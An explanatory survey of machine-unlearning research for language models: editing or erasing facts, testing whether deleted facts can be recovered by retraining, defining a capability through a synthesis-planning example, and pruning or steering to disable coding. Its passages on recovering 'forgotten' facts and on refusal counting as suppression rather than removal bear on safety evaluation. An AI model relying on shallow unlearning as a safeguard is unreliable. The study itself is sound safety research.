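Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how a method had changed it, and measured precision as the AUC with which these scores pick out the forget groups' weights. In the smaller model, the existing method that best suppressed email addresses was SimNPO, a relative of the preference method described below. Its precision was 0.515, barely above chance. They also ran a simple gradient method that was told which weights to change, so its precision was much higher, at 0.915. It also forgot slightly better than SimNPO, kept more of the retain set and leaked the fewest addresses in a later recovery test. Location thus seems to matter for removing a fact even if it does not matter for overriding one. The evidence is limited because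 SimNPO resisted recovery just as well for the numerical fields, and because ordinary training does not confine facts to a chosen 5% of the weights.

### Overwriting one association

Meng and colleagues' editing method, rank-one model editing or ROME, treats one weight matrix *W* in a middle-layer MLP as a lookup table. The matrix receives a vector *k*, the key, which represents the subject, and returns a vector *v* = *Wk*, the value, which carries the subject's properties. ROME looks for a new matrix *Ŵ* that returns a chosen value *v*\* for the subject's key *k*\* and otherwise disturbs the table as little as possible, measured by the squared error over the existing keys. The solution is

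*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*).

*C* describes how the entries of ordinary keys vary together, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives *Wk*\* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) = *v*\*, as required. For any other key *k*, the output changes by Λ(*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*). As in the LEACE formula, the inverse matrix shifts the change away from directions that are common in ordinary data. Suppose keys have two entries, *C* is [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and *k*\* is (1, 0). The output for the key (1, 1) then changes half as much as the output for *k*\*, and the output for (1, 2) does not change, even though (1, 2) overlaps with *k*\*.

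ROME finds *k*\* by averaging the key at the last token of the subject's name over 50 short random prefixes. It finds *v*\* by searching for a vector that makes the model output the new object, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a". The weights change only in the last step, when ROME adds the update to *W*.

The update is a column vector times a row vector, so every row of the matrix changes by a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use this regularity to identify the edited layer, and how to identify the edited relation from the altered matrix. Someone with a copy of the edited weights might therefore find out that the developer had changed a date of birth.

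Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, for 7,500 test cases. After the edit, the new object was more probable than the old one in practically all cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that should have kept the old object, the old object was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did about as well on the original wording, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine, but it still gave astronomy as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist, as it had before the edit.

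The vaccine example shows a difficulty with using ROME for deletion. ROME writes a new association instead of just removing the old one, so the developer has to pick a replacement for the birthday, and the model may invent details that fit it. The score also counts an edit as successful once the new object becomes more likely than the old one, so the true date could still be the second most likely answer. Each edit also works in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle's city does not change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark. The developer would need a second edit to stop the model from naming the woman when someone asks who was born on that date.

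ROME edits one fact at a time. AlphaEdit, a later method based on ROME, adds protection for the facts to be kept, but it produced the least forgetting of the methods in Boglioni and colleagues' comparison. More aggressive settings lowered the model's performance on the forget and retain sets almost equally.

### Training against the fact

Gradient ascent needs no theory of where the fact is. Ordinary training adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce the loss −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to the right answer *y* after the prompt *x*. Gradient ascent takes examples from the forget set *D*_f and moves the weights the other way:

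*θ* ← *θ* + *η* ∇E[−log *p*(*y* | *x*)], averaged over (*x*, *y*) in *D*_f,

where *η* sets the size of the step. Unlike ROME, this can change every weight in the model, usually by a small amount.

The loss has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point. The model computes a score for each possible next word and then converts the scores into probabilities. The push on the right answer's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is that answer's probability, so the push is strongest when the answer has practically disappeared. The method also penalizes every word in a training sentence such as "She was born on 3 May", and the model still needs most of those words. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traces the collapse of general performance to this penalty on all words, including common ones. It also reports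 that, across six unlearning methods, much of the target knowledge could still be recovered without changing the weights.

The usual remedy, called gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set, so that the method minimises −*L*_forget + *αL*_retain, where *L* is the loss on each set and *α* sets the balance. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forgetting part itself. It compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original. If *R* is the current probability of the answer divided by its original probability, the loss is

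*L*_NPO = −(2/*β*) E[log *σ*(−*β* log *R*)] = (2/*β*) E[log(1 + *R^β*)],

where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) and *β* is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero, and it approaches zero as the answer's probability does. Differentiating it gives the same step as gradient ascent multiplied by 2*R^β*/(1 + *R^β*). The factor is 1 at the start, when *R* = 1, and shrinks towards 0 as the model forgets. With the common setting *β* = 0.1 it shrinks slowly. When the answer is a thousand times less probable than before, the factor is still about 0.67.

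NPO can also change any weight, but it diverges from the original model more gradually. It often fails to forget a fact beyond the exact examples used in training. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, with several ways of asking for a deleted fact. If the model should forget that Prince William is Prince Charles's son, it should also fail when the question is reworded, uses Charles's full name, asks for William's father or asks for the birthday of Charles's son. The methods consistently generalised poorly, and the target facts tended to persist in the middle layers. This fits Meng and colleagues' account of recall if the training mainly changed how later layers use the fact and left the middle layers supplying it as before.

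### Damage to similar facts

Unlearning a fact can also weaken other knowledge. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* found that training a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris also weakened its knowledge that the capital of Italy is Rome, by about 75% as much. Training can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by weakening the connection between France and Paris, but it could also do so by weakening the model's knowledge of what "capital" means or that a noun often follows "is".

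The details suggest that the effect came mostly from the word "capital". It barely appeared in languages with other alphabets. It also applied only to correct answers, so "The capital of Italy is Paris" did not become less likely. It was somewhat stronger for countries closer to France, with exceptions. In the example of the woman's birthday, the equivalent would be a model that gets worse at recalling everyone's birthday.

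Training on the retain set repairs some of this damage. The progress report recommends preventing it instead, with a rule called disruption masking, which changes a weight only if forgetting and training on the retain set would move it in the same direction. In the report's comparisons, more selective methods could apply much stronger unlearning with less disruption, and the results were more resistant to later retraining.

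### Facts that other facts imply

Even a perfectly targeted deletion can fail if the model can infer the fact from others it still stores. If the woman has a twin brother and the model stores his birthday, it can still supply hers. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested this with 200 target facts in each of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. After unlearning, they collected related facts that the model still held with some confidence, and used a second model to rate how confidently the target could be inferred from them. In most settings, the measured effectiveness of unlearning was at least 20% lower than when they tested the target fact alone, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. In one case, the model apparently no longer stored the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but the second model could still infer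 it because the first linked the architects to a property company and that company to the building.

To delete a fact from a model, a developer also has to remove enough related facts that the deleted one can't be inferred from the rest. Suppose the target is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two characters in Harry Potter, are siblings. The model also stores the facts that Arthur is the father of both and that Molly is the mother of both. Either shared parent is enough to infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings, so the developer has to delete at least one child's link to Arthur and at least one child's link to Molly.

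Not every such pair is enough. If the developer deletes Arthur's link to Ginny and Molly's link to Ron, the model still stores that Arthur is Ron's father and Molly is Ginny's mother. If it also stores that Arthur and Molly are married, it can probably recover the deleted links. A successful deletion must also break the longer chains that the marriage creates.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, treat this as a minimum-cut problem, a standard problem in graph theory. People are points in a network and facts are the lines between them. A set of facts *S* is a cut if every chain that implies the target contains at least one member of *S*. Each fact *t* has a cost *u*(*t*), which is the model's confidence in it, and the method picks the cut with the smallest total cost:

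minimise Σ *u*(*t*) over the facts *t* in *S*.

The method uses the model's confidence in a fact as a proxy for the harm of losing it, so it prefers to delete facts the model was less sure of. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 for Arthur and Ron, 0.6 for Arthur and Ginny, 0.7 for Molly and Ron, 0.8 for Molly and Ginny, and 0.9 for the marriage. Removing the lowest-confidence link from each of the two short chains would give a total of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, but the marriage would still connect Ron to Ginny through Arthur and Molly. The minimum cut instead removes both of Ginny's links, for a total of 1.4. Ron's links to his parents remain, but deleting one fact about siblings has also deleted both of Ginny's parents, which is a considerable loss.

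To find the chains, the method asks the model about the people involved and also decodes names that appear in the model's middle layers but not in its answers. A language model then checks whether each chain implies the target. After choosing the cut, the developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, such as gradient ascent or NPO, to the target and the facts in the cut.

Wang, Niu and colleagues tried this on 100 Harry Potter facts in each of two models. They compared it with unlearning only the target facts and with unlearning every supporting fact they had found. The first number in each table cell shows how far unlearning weakened the supporting chains, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success). The second is the share of nearby, unrelated facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

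| Model and method | Targets only | Targets and minimum cut | Targets and all supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.926 / 0.745 | 0.963 / 0.707 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, NPO | 0.794 / 0.889 | 0.926 / 0.777 | 0.965 / 0.647 |
| Gemma4-31B, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 0.690 / 0.905 | 1.000 / 0.000 |
| Gemma4-31B, NPO | 0.568 / 0.897 | 0.700 / 0.900 | 1.000 / 0.000 |

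On Gemma, deleting all the supporting facts ruined the model, and its score on a reasoning test also fell to zero. With the minimum cut and gradient ascent, the reasoning score was 0.698, compared with 0.740 after unlearning only the targets and 0.814 before any unlearning. On Qwen, the cut broke nearly as many chains as the full deletion, but it changed noticeably more of the nearby facts than unlearning only the targets did. The values in the first column are surprisingly high for a method that wasn't applied to the supporting facts, probably because of spillover like that seen with France and Italy.

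The cut protects only against chains that the search has found. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, about half the 2,794 that Wang, Niu and colleagues obtained from a reference network built from the books, and it found none for 7% of the targets. Success also declined as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score over five unlearning methods was 0.99 for 50 facts, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Cutting a link in the weights also doesn't help if a user supplies that link in the prompt.

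### Whether the information leaves the weights

A model that no longer gives the birthday may have lost it or may only have stopped showing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, state precisely what loss would mean. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model trained in that world and then made to forget the year should end up with the same weights, apart from chance differences in training. In symbols, if *Y* is the true answer, *θ* the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method, removal is complete when

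*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

No one can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They took facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and made a model forget all of them. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the remaining 157. Retraining could not teach the model these held-out answers, so if it got them right, they must have been in the weights all along, and retraining had only undone whatever was hiding them.

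The experiments mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, training on random wrong answers, and representation misdirection, which disrupts the model's activations on the unwanted topic. The recovery rate was the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in the original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that unlearning had not reduced accuracy on the retain set by more than 5%. On the dates of historical events, most of the forgotten answers were still recoverable even when representation misdirection was strong enough to lower retain accuracy to 25%.

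Deeb and Roger got a different result when they ran the same test on made-up names and years of birth that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. Representation misdirection again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. (An earlier version of the paper reported recovery here too, because some names in the data appeared more than once with different birthdays.) The test can detect hidden birthdays. When Deeb and Roger stored birthdays in the first half of the layers and trained only the second half to forget them, accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

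So the two gradient methods may really have removed most of the invented birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on facts taught this way can make unlearning look more robust than it is. They had only one dataset of this kind, so their explanation is unconfirmed. A real person's birthday is more like the historical dates, because a model learns it from web pages during its original training. The developer should therefore expect current methods to hide such a birthday rather than remove it.

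A low recovery rate on this test does not prove that the facts were removed, because a method might hide each fact differently, in which case retraining on some would not reveal the others. The test also requires facts that are independent. Deeb and Roger note that it therefore cannot be used for a capability such as coding, where practice on some problems helps with the rest.

### The wording of the training text

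How a model learned a fact also affects how hard the fact is to delete. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned several small models on the same invented biographies in different wordings, then applied the same unlearning methods to each. Facts seen in three paraphrases were harder to remove than facts seen in one. Paraphrasing the facts to be kept helped, because the model retained them better while it lost the others. Paraphrasing both groups of facts improved unlearning overall. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more orderly way, which makes it easier to isolate one.

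The arrangement of facts within a passage mattered even more. Wu and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and keeping on a scale where 0.5 means that the model loses the facts it should keep at the same rate as those it should forget. When each training text stated a single fact, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When a paragraph combined several facts and only some were meant to be deleted, nearly all the scores were close to 0.5, so unlearning was almost useless. It worked better if the developer deleted every fact in the paragraph, or if each fact had its own sentence.

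All of these models learned the facts by fine-tuning, so Deeb and Roger's warning applies. Nobody has yet confirmed the pattern for facts from a model's original training. If it holds there, the woman's request would be hard to meet, because a typical biographical sentence gives her date of birth together with her profession and home town, which she may want the model to keep. A developer could write training texts with one fact per sentence, but would have to guess which facts people will later want to remove. Wu and colleagues point out that celebrities may differ on whether they want a model to forget the family details in a Wikipedia article.

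## What a capability is, with synthesis planning as the example

A definition of a capability has to start from tasks. A developer who deletes a birthday can write down the exact fact the model should lose, but the safety team can only describe the tasks at which its chemistry assistant should fail.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring skills from one model to another, gives a formal version. Let *Q* be a family of tasks, *P* the range of prompts that people might use to set them, and *m* a score for what the model *M* does with task *q* under prompt *p*. The model has the capability if

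E[*m*(*M*; *q*, *p*)] ≥ *τ*, averaged over *q* in *Q* and *p* in *P*,

where the threshold *τ* is the score that counts as success, and if small changes in wording do not alter the result. For synthesis planning, *Q* would be a range of target molecules, and *m* could be 1 for a workable route and 0 for anything else.

The formula as written allows *Q* to consist entirely of molecules whose routes appear in the training data, so a model could pass by reproducing those routes. The family must therefore include unseen tasks, and the model must succeed on those too.

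### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers have long argued about whether a skill is more than a stock of facts. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and held that knowing how does not reduce to knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his arguments. One is that telling a stupid player of a game a list of truths, however long, would not make him a clever one. Another is that if acting intelligently always required first considering a proposition, there would be an infinite regress, because considering a proposition can itself be done well or badly and so would require first considering another.

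Ryle borrowed a third argument from Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a premise, "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". The student accepts this too but still does not see that the conclusion follows. More premises of the same kind will not help, because the student lacks the ability to draw the inference.

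Stanley and Williamson (2001) defended the opposite view in *Knowing How*. They argued that knowing how to swim is knowing that a particular way of swimming is a way you could swim. This is knowledge of a fact, like knowing where the piano is. They could answer the regress by pointing out that people use knowledge without first contemplating it, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without a thought.

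The obvious objection is that an instructor can point at a swimmer and truthfully tell you "that is a way in which you could swim", and you may still be unable to swim. Defenders of the view reply that you have to know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which you don't get by watching from the poolside. Critics find this notion obscure, or suspect that it already includes the skill. Pavese, a defender of the view, compares a practical mode of presentation to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the machine can already carry out.

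These philosophers were writing about people, but their views have consequences for deletion. If Ryle is right, deleting facts cannot remove a skill, although it can remove material the skill works on. If Stanley and Williamson are right, losing a particular piece of knowledge would mean losing the skill, but that knowledge is held in a practical form that might survive the deletion of every sentence describing how to plan a synthesis. On Pavese's account, the developer would have to remove the ability to carry out one of the parts, or to combine them. So neither side gives a reason to expect that deleting associations like the woman's birthday, one after another, would stop a model from planning.

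After brain surgery, the patient HM could no longer form memories of facts or events, yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. This seems to show that a skill can improve without new facts, though critics of this reading note that someone had to tell HM what the task was before each trial. The equivalent for a model would be a planner that has lost its knowledge of a reaction but works as before once a user describes that reaction in the prompt.

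### Planning a synthesis of aspirin

Aspirin, which students often make in school laboratories, is an easy target to work back from.

The planner begins by reading the structure. Aspirin is a ring of six carbon atoms with two groups attached to neighbouring carbons. One is a carboxylic acid, and the other is an ester, here a small acetyl group joined to the ring through an oxygen atom. Next, the planner chooses a bond to break on paper. The bond between the oxygen and the acetyl group is a better choice than a bond in the ring, because breaking the ring would leave fragments that are harder to work with than aspirin itself. The planner then has to recall a reaction that forms the chosen bond. Acetic anhydride forms it by reacting with an OH group, so the molecule one step back is salicylic acid, which has an OH group in place of aspirin's ester. Suppliers sell both salicylic acid and acetic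 anhydride, so the plan is complete after one step.

The order of steps matters only in longer plans. Suppose the school has no salicylic acid but has oil of wintergreen. Its main component, methyl salicylate, is salicylic acid with an extra methyl group, which students can remove by hydrolysis (splitting a molecule with water). They should do this before adding the acetyl group, because hydrolysis would tend to split that off too.

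Two of these parts are facts: what acetic anhydride does to OH groups, and what suppliers sell. The first is a rule that applies to many molecules, so using it also takes some skill in recognising where it fits. Reading the structure is ordinary chemical understanding, which a model also needs to name a compound or explain how a drug dissolves. Noticing that a later step would undo an earlier one is general reasoning, which cooking also requires. The parts specific to planning are choosing the bond based on what will be obtainable several steps further back, and repeating the whole cycle until only purchasable materials remain.

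This last part is easy for aspirin, but the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten plausible bonds to break at each step, there are 100,000 ways to go back five steps.

*Synthelite* (Nguyen, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that divides the work between a language model and ordinary software. The model looks at the target and describes the next backward step in a sentence. A retrieval program compares the sentence with descriptions of 40,000 reaction templates, which are general patterns for reactions, and the model picks the best match from the results. The model repeats this process until it has drafted a route. A tree search then tries reactions similar to those in the draft to find a combination that ends in materials in stock. The model gets three attempts at a draft and criticises its earlier ones before trying again. The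 planner uses templates because language models often make mistakes when they write molecules in chemical notation.

Nguyen and colleagues used 190 difficult targets from patents to test how much each part contributes. With a single draft and no search, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 47% and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 51%. Two more attempts raised this to 62% and 69%, and adding the search brought both to about 74%. A target counts as solved if its route ends in purchasable materials, and nobody made the molecules in a laboratory. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

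Another of their tests separates planning from knowledge of reactions. AiZynthFinder, the conventional planning program that supplied the template library, found routes to all 20 targets in a sample. When the routes also had to begin from a particular starting material, it found one for only one target, while Synthelite with Gemini found them for 19. Both systems had the same reactions available, so the difference came from how they chose among them. Programs without a language model can also make such choices well. Nguyen and colleagues cite Tango\*, a search program with a scoring function designed for this kind of constraint, which solves all the targets.

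Deleting reactions from the language model's weights might therefore achieve little in a system like this, because the templates come from outside the model. The model would still need enough chemistry to describe a sensible step.

### Four borderline cases

A model that has memorised a thousand published routes but solves no new target has no planning capability under the definition, however well it does on those thousand molecules. A developer could treat the routes as a thousand separate items to delete. Such a model is hard to recognise because training data are so large that they often include the test questions. One remedy is to use tasks newer than the model. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests everyday planning with 6,885 wikiHow procedures and a second set of 214 procedures from articles created in 2026. On the newer set, the share of plans without a critical error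 was 16.2 percentage points lower, averaged over 14 model configurations and after matching for subject and length. Memorisation may explain part of this drop, but the two sets were also created differently, and the models' ranking stayed much the same.

A stored written protocol is harder to classify because it consists entirely of instructions. Suppose a model can reproduce a school worksheet on making aspirin word for word but can't work out what to do if the salicylic acid runs out. The worksheet describes a procedure, but it covers one task rather than a family of tasks, and the model has memorised it as it would a poem or a date, so removing it means removing memorised text.

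Some evidence suggests that one can do this without much harm to reasoning. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for directions in a model's weights that few texts use. Moving the weights along such a direction barely changes the loss averaged over many texts, whereas moving them along a direction that many texts share changes it a good deal. They removed the directions that few texts use from three layers of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised passages exactly, and afterwards it could continue 3.4%. On memorised historical quotations, the figure fell to 16.1%.

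The model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on tests of logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on recalling facts and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. In one example, it worked through a word problem about sheep exactly as before, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The edit targeted recitation in general, and nobody tried it on a single protocol. Still, the results suggest that recited instructions can be separated from the ability to reason in the weights. The drop in arithmetic suggests that a skill may depend on stored pieces that are more like facts.

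The reverse case is a model that can recall every reaction but cannot plan a synthesis. Rahmani and colleagues found a mild version of this when they gave models all the correct steps of a procedure in shuffled order. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the twelve models at this task, restored the original order for 63.0% of procedures overall, but the rate fell from 86.8% for two-step procedures to 33.1% for those with nine or more steps. The measure is strict, because some steps can be swapped without harm, and the same model wrote plans without a critical error for 92.1% of the tasks. The model can therefore plan, but the test shows that having all the steps of a procedure does not guarantee the ability to order them.

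A model that knew the reactions but could not plan would lack the capability, and a safety team that judged it by its knowledge of reactions would overrate the danger. The team could also underrate the danger, because someone could attach software like AiZynthFinder to the model. That software is little more than a library of reactions, a search procedure and a program for suggesting steps. It therefore matters whether *M* in the definition stands for the model alone or for the model with the tools its users are likely to have.

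Finally, a model may be able to plan but decline to. If it refuses under nearly every ordinary prompt, its average score is close to zero, and the formula wrongly counts the capability as absent. A swimmer who refuses to get into the water still knows how to swim. Both philosophical camps could accept this, since they agree that a pianist who has lost her arms may still know how to play, and disagree only about whether she has also kept a general ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need training to acquire.

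For removal, the average over prompts is therefore the wrong test. A developer who wants to show that a capability is gone has to show that the score stays below the threshold under the most effective prompt anyone can find:

max over *p* of E[*m*(*M*; *q*, *p*)] < *τ*, averaged over *q* in *Q*.

Even this test covers only prompting, and a full test would also include steering. A model that merely refuses fails the test, and its refusal counts as suppression.

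### Whether capabilities are more spread out than facts

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) give a general reason to expect capabilities to be hard to remove. They write that knowledge is typically localised, while capabilities emerge when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different domains. They infer that capabilities are more distributed through the weights, and that harmful capabilities can arise from pieces of knowledge that are harmless on their own.

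Barez and colleagues also rank targets by how hard they are to remove. The effect of specific training examples is relatively easy to remove, and general knowledge learned from many examples is harder. The hardest to remove is knowledge whose danger depends on who uses it, or which combines with other abilities to produce behaviour that no particular example accounts for. Targets higher in the ranking are harder to trace back to training data. The paper argues for all this without measuring it, so the claims should be considered separately.

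The aspirin example fits the idea that capabilities come from combinations. So does a study of where simple mathematical reasoning comes from. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and asked each 40 factual questions and 40 that required arithmetic, the slope of a line or the solution of an equation. For each answer, they ranked 5 million training documents by influence, which estimates how much more probable the answer would become if a document had counted slightly more in training. The influence of document *x* is

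*I*(*x*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*x*, *θ*),

where *f* is the log-probability of the answer, *L* the loss on the document, *θ* the weights and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A document scores highly if training on it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

In the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents for a question contained its answer for 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of reasoning questions. In the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those answers weren't influential. Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that show how to calculate a slope, in equations or code.

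If synthesis planning works the same way, deleting known routes will not remove the capability, because the model will have learned the method from documents about other molecules. But Ruis and colleagues studied only simple mathematics, and their 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data. Their results are also mixed on how much the influence is concentrated in a few documents. Individual documents mattered less for reasoning than for facts, as one would expect if the models draw on something general. Yet in the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones, though this difference may be noise.

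Influence scores are not fully reliable. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact, so the absence of an answer from the top documents is weaker evidence than it seems. The contrast between facts and reasoning is more reliable, because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both. They also found that accuracy fell more when they removed influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained it than when they removed the same number at random.

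Experiments that change the training data avoid this problem. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn better from language, code and mathematics if they first train on abstract sequences produced by simple algorithms. These sequences contain no facts about the world, so at least part of what helps a model reason does not come from facts, and that part would presumably remain after deleting them. An earlier paper, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), found that particular kinds of sequence improve particular skills.

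The modular structures in that title are hard to reconcile with the claim that capabilities are more distributed than facts, and so are the results of Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They studied attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer. They switched off random sets of heads, measured the model's performance on a task, and used regression to estimate each head's contribution. Switching off as few as five heads lowered scores on mathematics or coding tests by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely intact. Larger models tended to be more localised than smaller ones.

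But a model that kept only these heads and lost most of the others did poorly, so the skill needs these heads but also depends on others. Bair and colleagues also found heads that many different tasks rely on. A skill can apparently depend on parts all over the network and still fail without a few of them, which makes it easier to disable than to remove entirely.

Facts may be less localised than Barez and colleagues assume. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that a model uses different subsets of its weights for the same fact depending on the task, and that a fact it has learned to use in one task often fails to appear in another. Facts and skills also do not seem to be neatly separated in the weights, because Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged arithmetic even more than factual recall and spared logic. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026)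 treats the weights as divided into separate shares for facts, procedural skills and language, which may be adequate for its purpose of estimating a model's size from the facts it can recall.

The ranking of targets could still be right even if capabilities are no more spread out than facts. Its lower end looks too optimistic for language models. Removing the exact effect of one example requires retraining, and Deeb and Roger recovered most of the facts that models had learned in their original training and then supposedly forgotten. The upper end is better supported, because planning a dangerous synthesis uses nearly all the same knowledge and skills as planning a harmless one. It is unknown whether the choice of bonds has its own bottleneck, as arithmetic seems to. Bair and colleagues tested mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming, but not chemistry.

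## Disabling a skill in a trained model

A developer can try to disable a skill without knowing how the model stores it, and then measure the damage to other abilities. Most of these experiments target coding, a powerful skill that is easy to test and fairly harmless to experiment on. The usual test is MBPP, a set of short Python problems scored by whether the model's programs pass the test cases. To see which other abilities remain, researchers often use GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

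### Removing neurons

An early attempt came from Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*. Their method, selective pruning, deletes neurons, which here are mainly the individual entries of the vector in the middle of a feed-forward layer. For most texts a given neuron's activation is close to zero, so they took its average distance from zero on a dataset as a measure of its importance there:

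*I*(*D*, *n*) = average of |*z*| over the dataset *D*,

where *z* is the activation of neuron *n*. Each neuron then gets a score,

Score(*n*) = *I*(*D*_f, *n*) / (*I*(*D*_r, *n*) + *ε*),

where *D*_f is computer code, *D*_r is general text with most of the code filtered out, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. One that averages 0.9 on both scores about 1, so it stays in the model longer although it is more active on code.

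The method sets the weights into and out of the top-scoring 2% of neurons to zero, recalculates all the scores and repeats. Recalculating helps because when one part of a network is removed, another sometimes takes over its function.

In the largest model that Pochinkov and Schoots pruned from Meta's OPT family, with 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy at predicting the next word or symbol of code had fallen by about 80% when accuracy on other text had fallen by 20%. When accuracy on other text had fallen by only 5%, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. The results also depended on how the model had been trained. When feed-forward neurons were pruned from a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the gap between the losses on code and on other text reached 59.6 percentage points, compared with 46.2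 in a Pythia model of similar size. OPT was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and Pythia was not. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout makes neurons more specialised.

These numbers measure text prediction, and a model can fail at predicting code for reasons that have little to do with programming. If it loses track of brackets and indentation, its accuracy drops sharply, even if it could still explain how to sort a list. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether pruning removes knowledge of coding principles or only the ability to handle prompts in the usual format of code, and leave the question open. They expected pruning to be more likely than other methods to eradicate a behaviour, but did not test how quickly retraining would restore it, because of the resources required.

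Pruning also works badly when the skill to be kept resembles the skill to be removed. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to prune coding from several models while keeping school mathematics, but the models produced nonsense after losing 0.01% of their neurons. Pruning did remove mathematics while keeping coding. The failure may be due to neurons that serve both skills. Two neurons in a small Gemma model responded strongly to programming keywords but also to numbers, so deleting them would damage both skills.

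### Intervening while the model runs

Li, Sun and Weng therefore leave the neurons in place and change their inputs. Their first method, Neuron Adjust, records the input to each neuron on examples of the skill to be forgotten and of the skill to be kept. It summarises each set of inputs as a normal distribution, with means *μ*_f and *μ*_r and standard deviations *σ*_f and *σ*_r. When the model later processes a text, the method checks which distribution each input *v* fits better. If *v* fits the retained skill better, nothing happens. Otherwise, the method replaces it with

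*v*′ = *μ*_r − *σ*_r(*v* − *μ*_f)/*σ*_f

with probability *p*_f/(*p*_r + *p*_f), where *p*_f and *p*_r are the densities of the two distributions at *v*.

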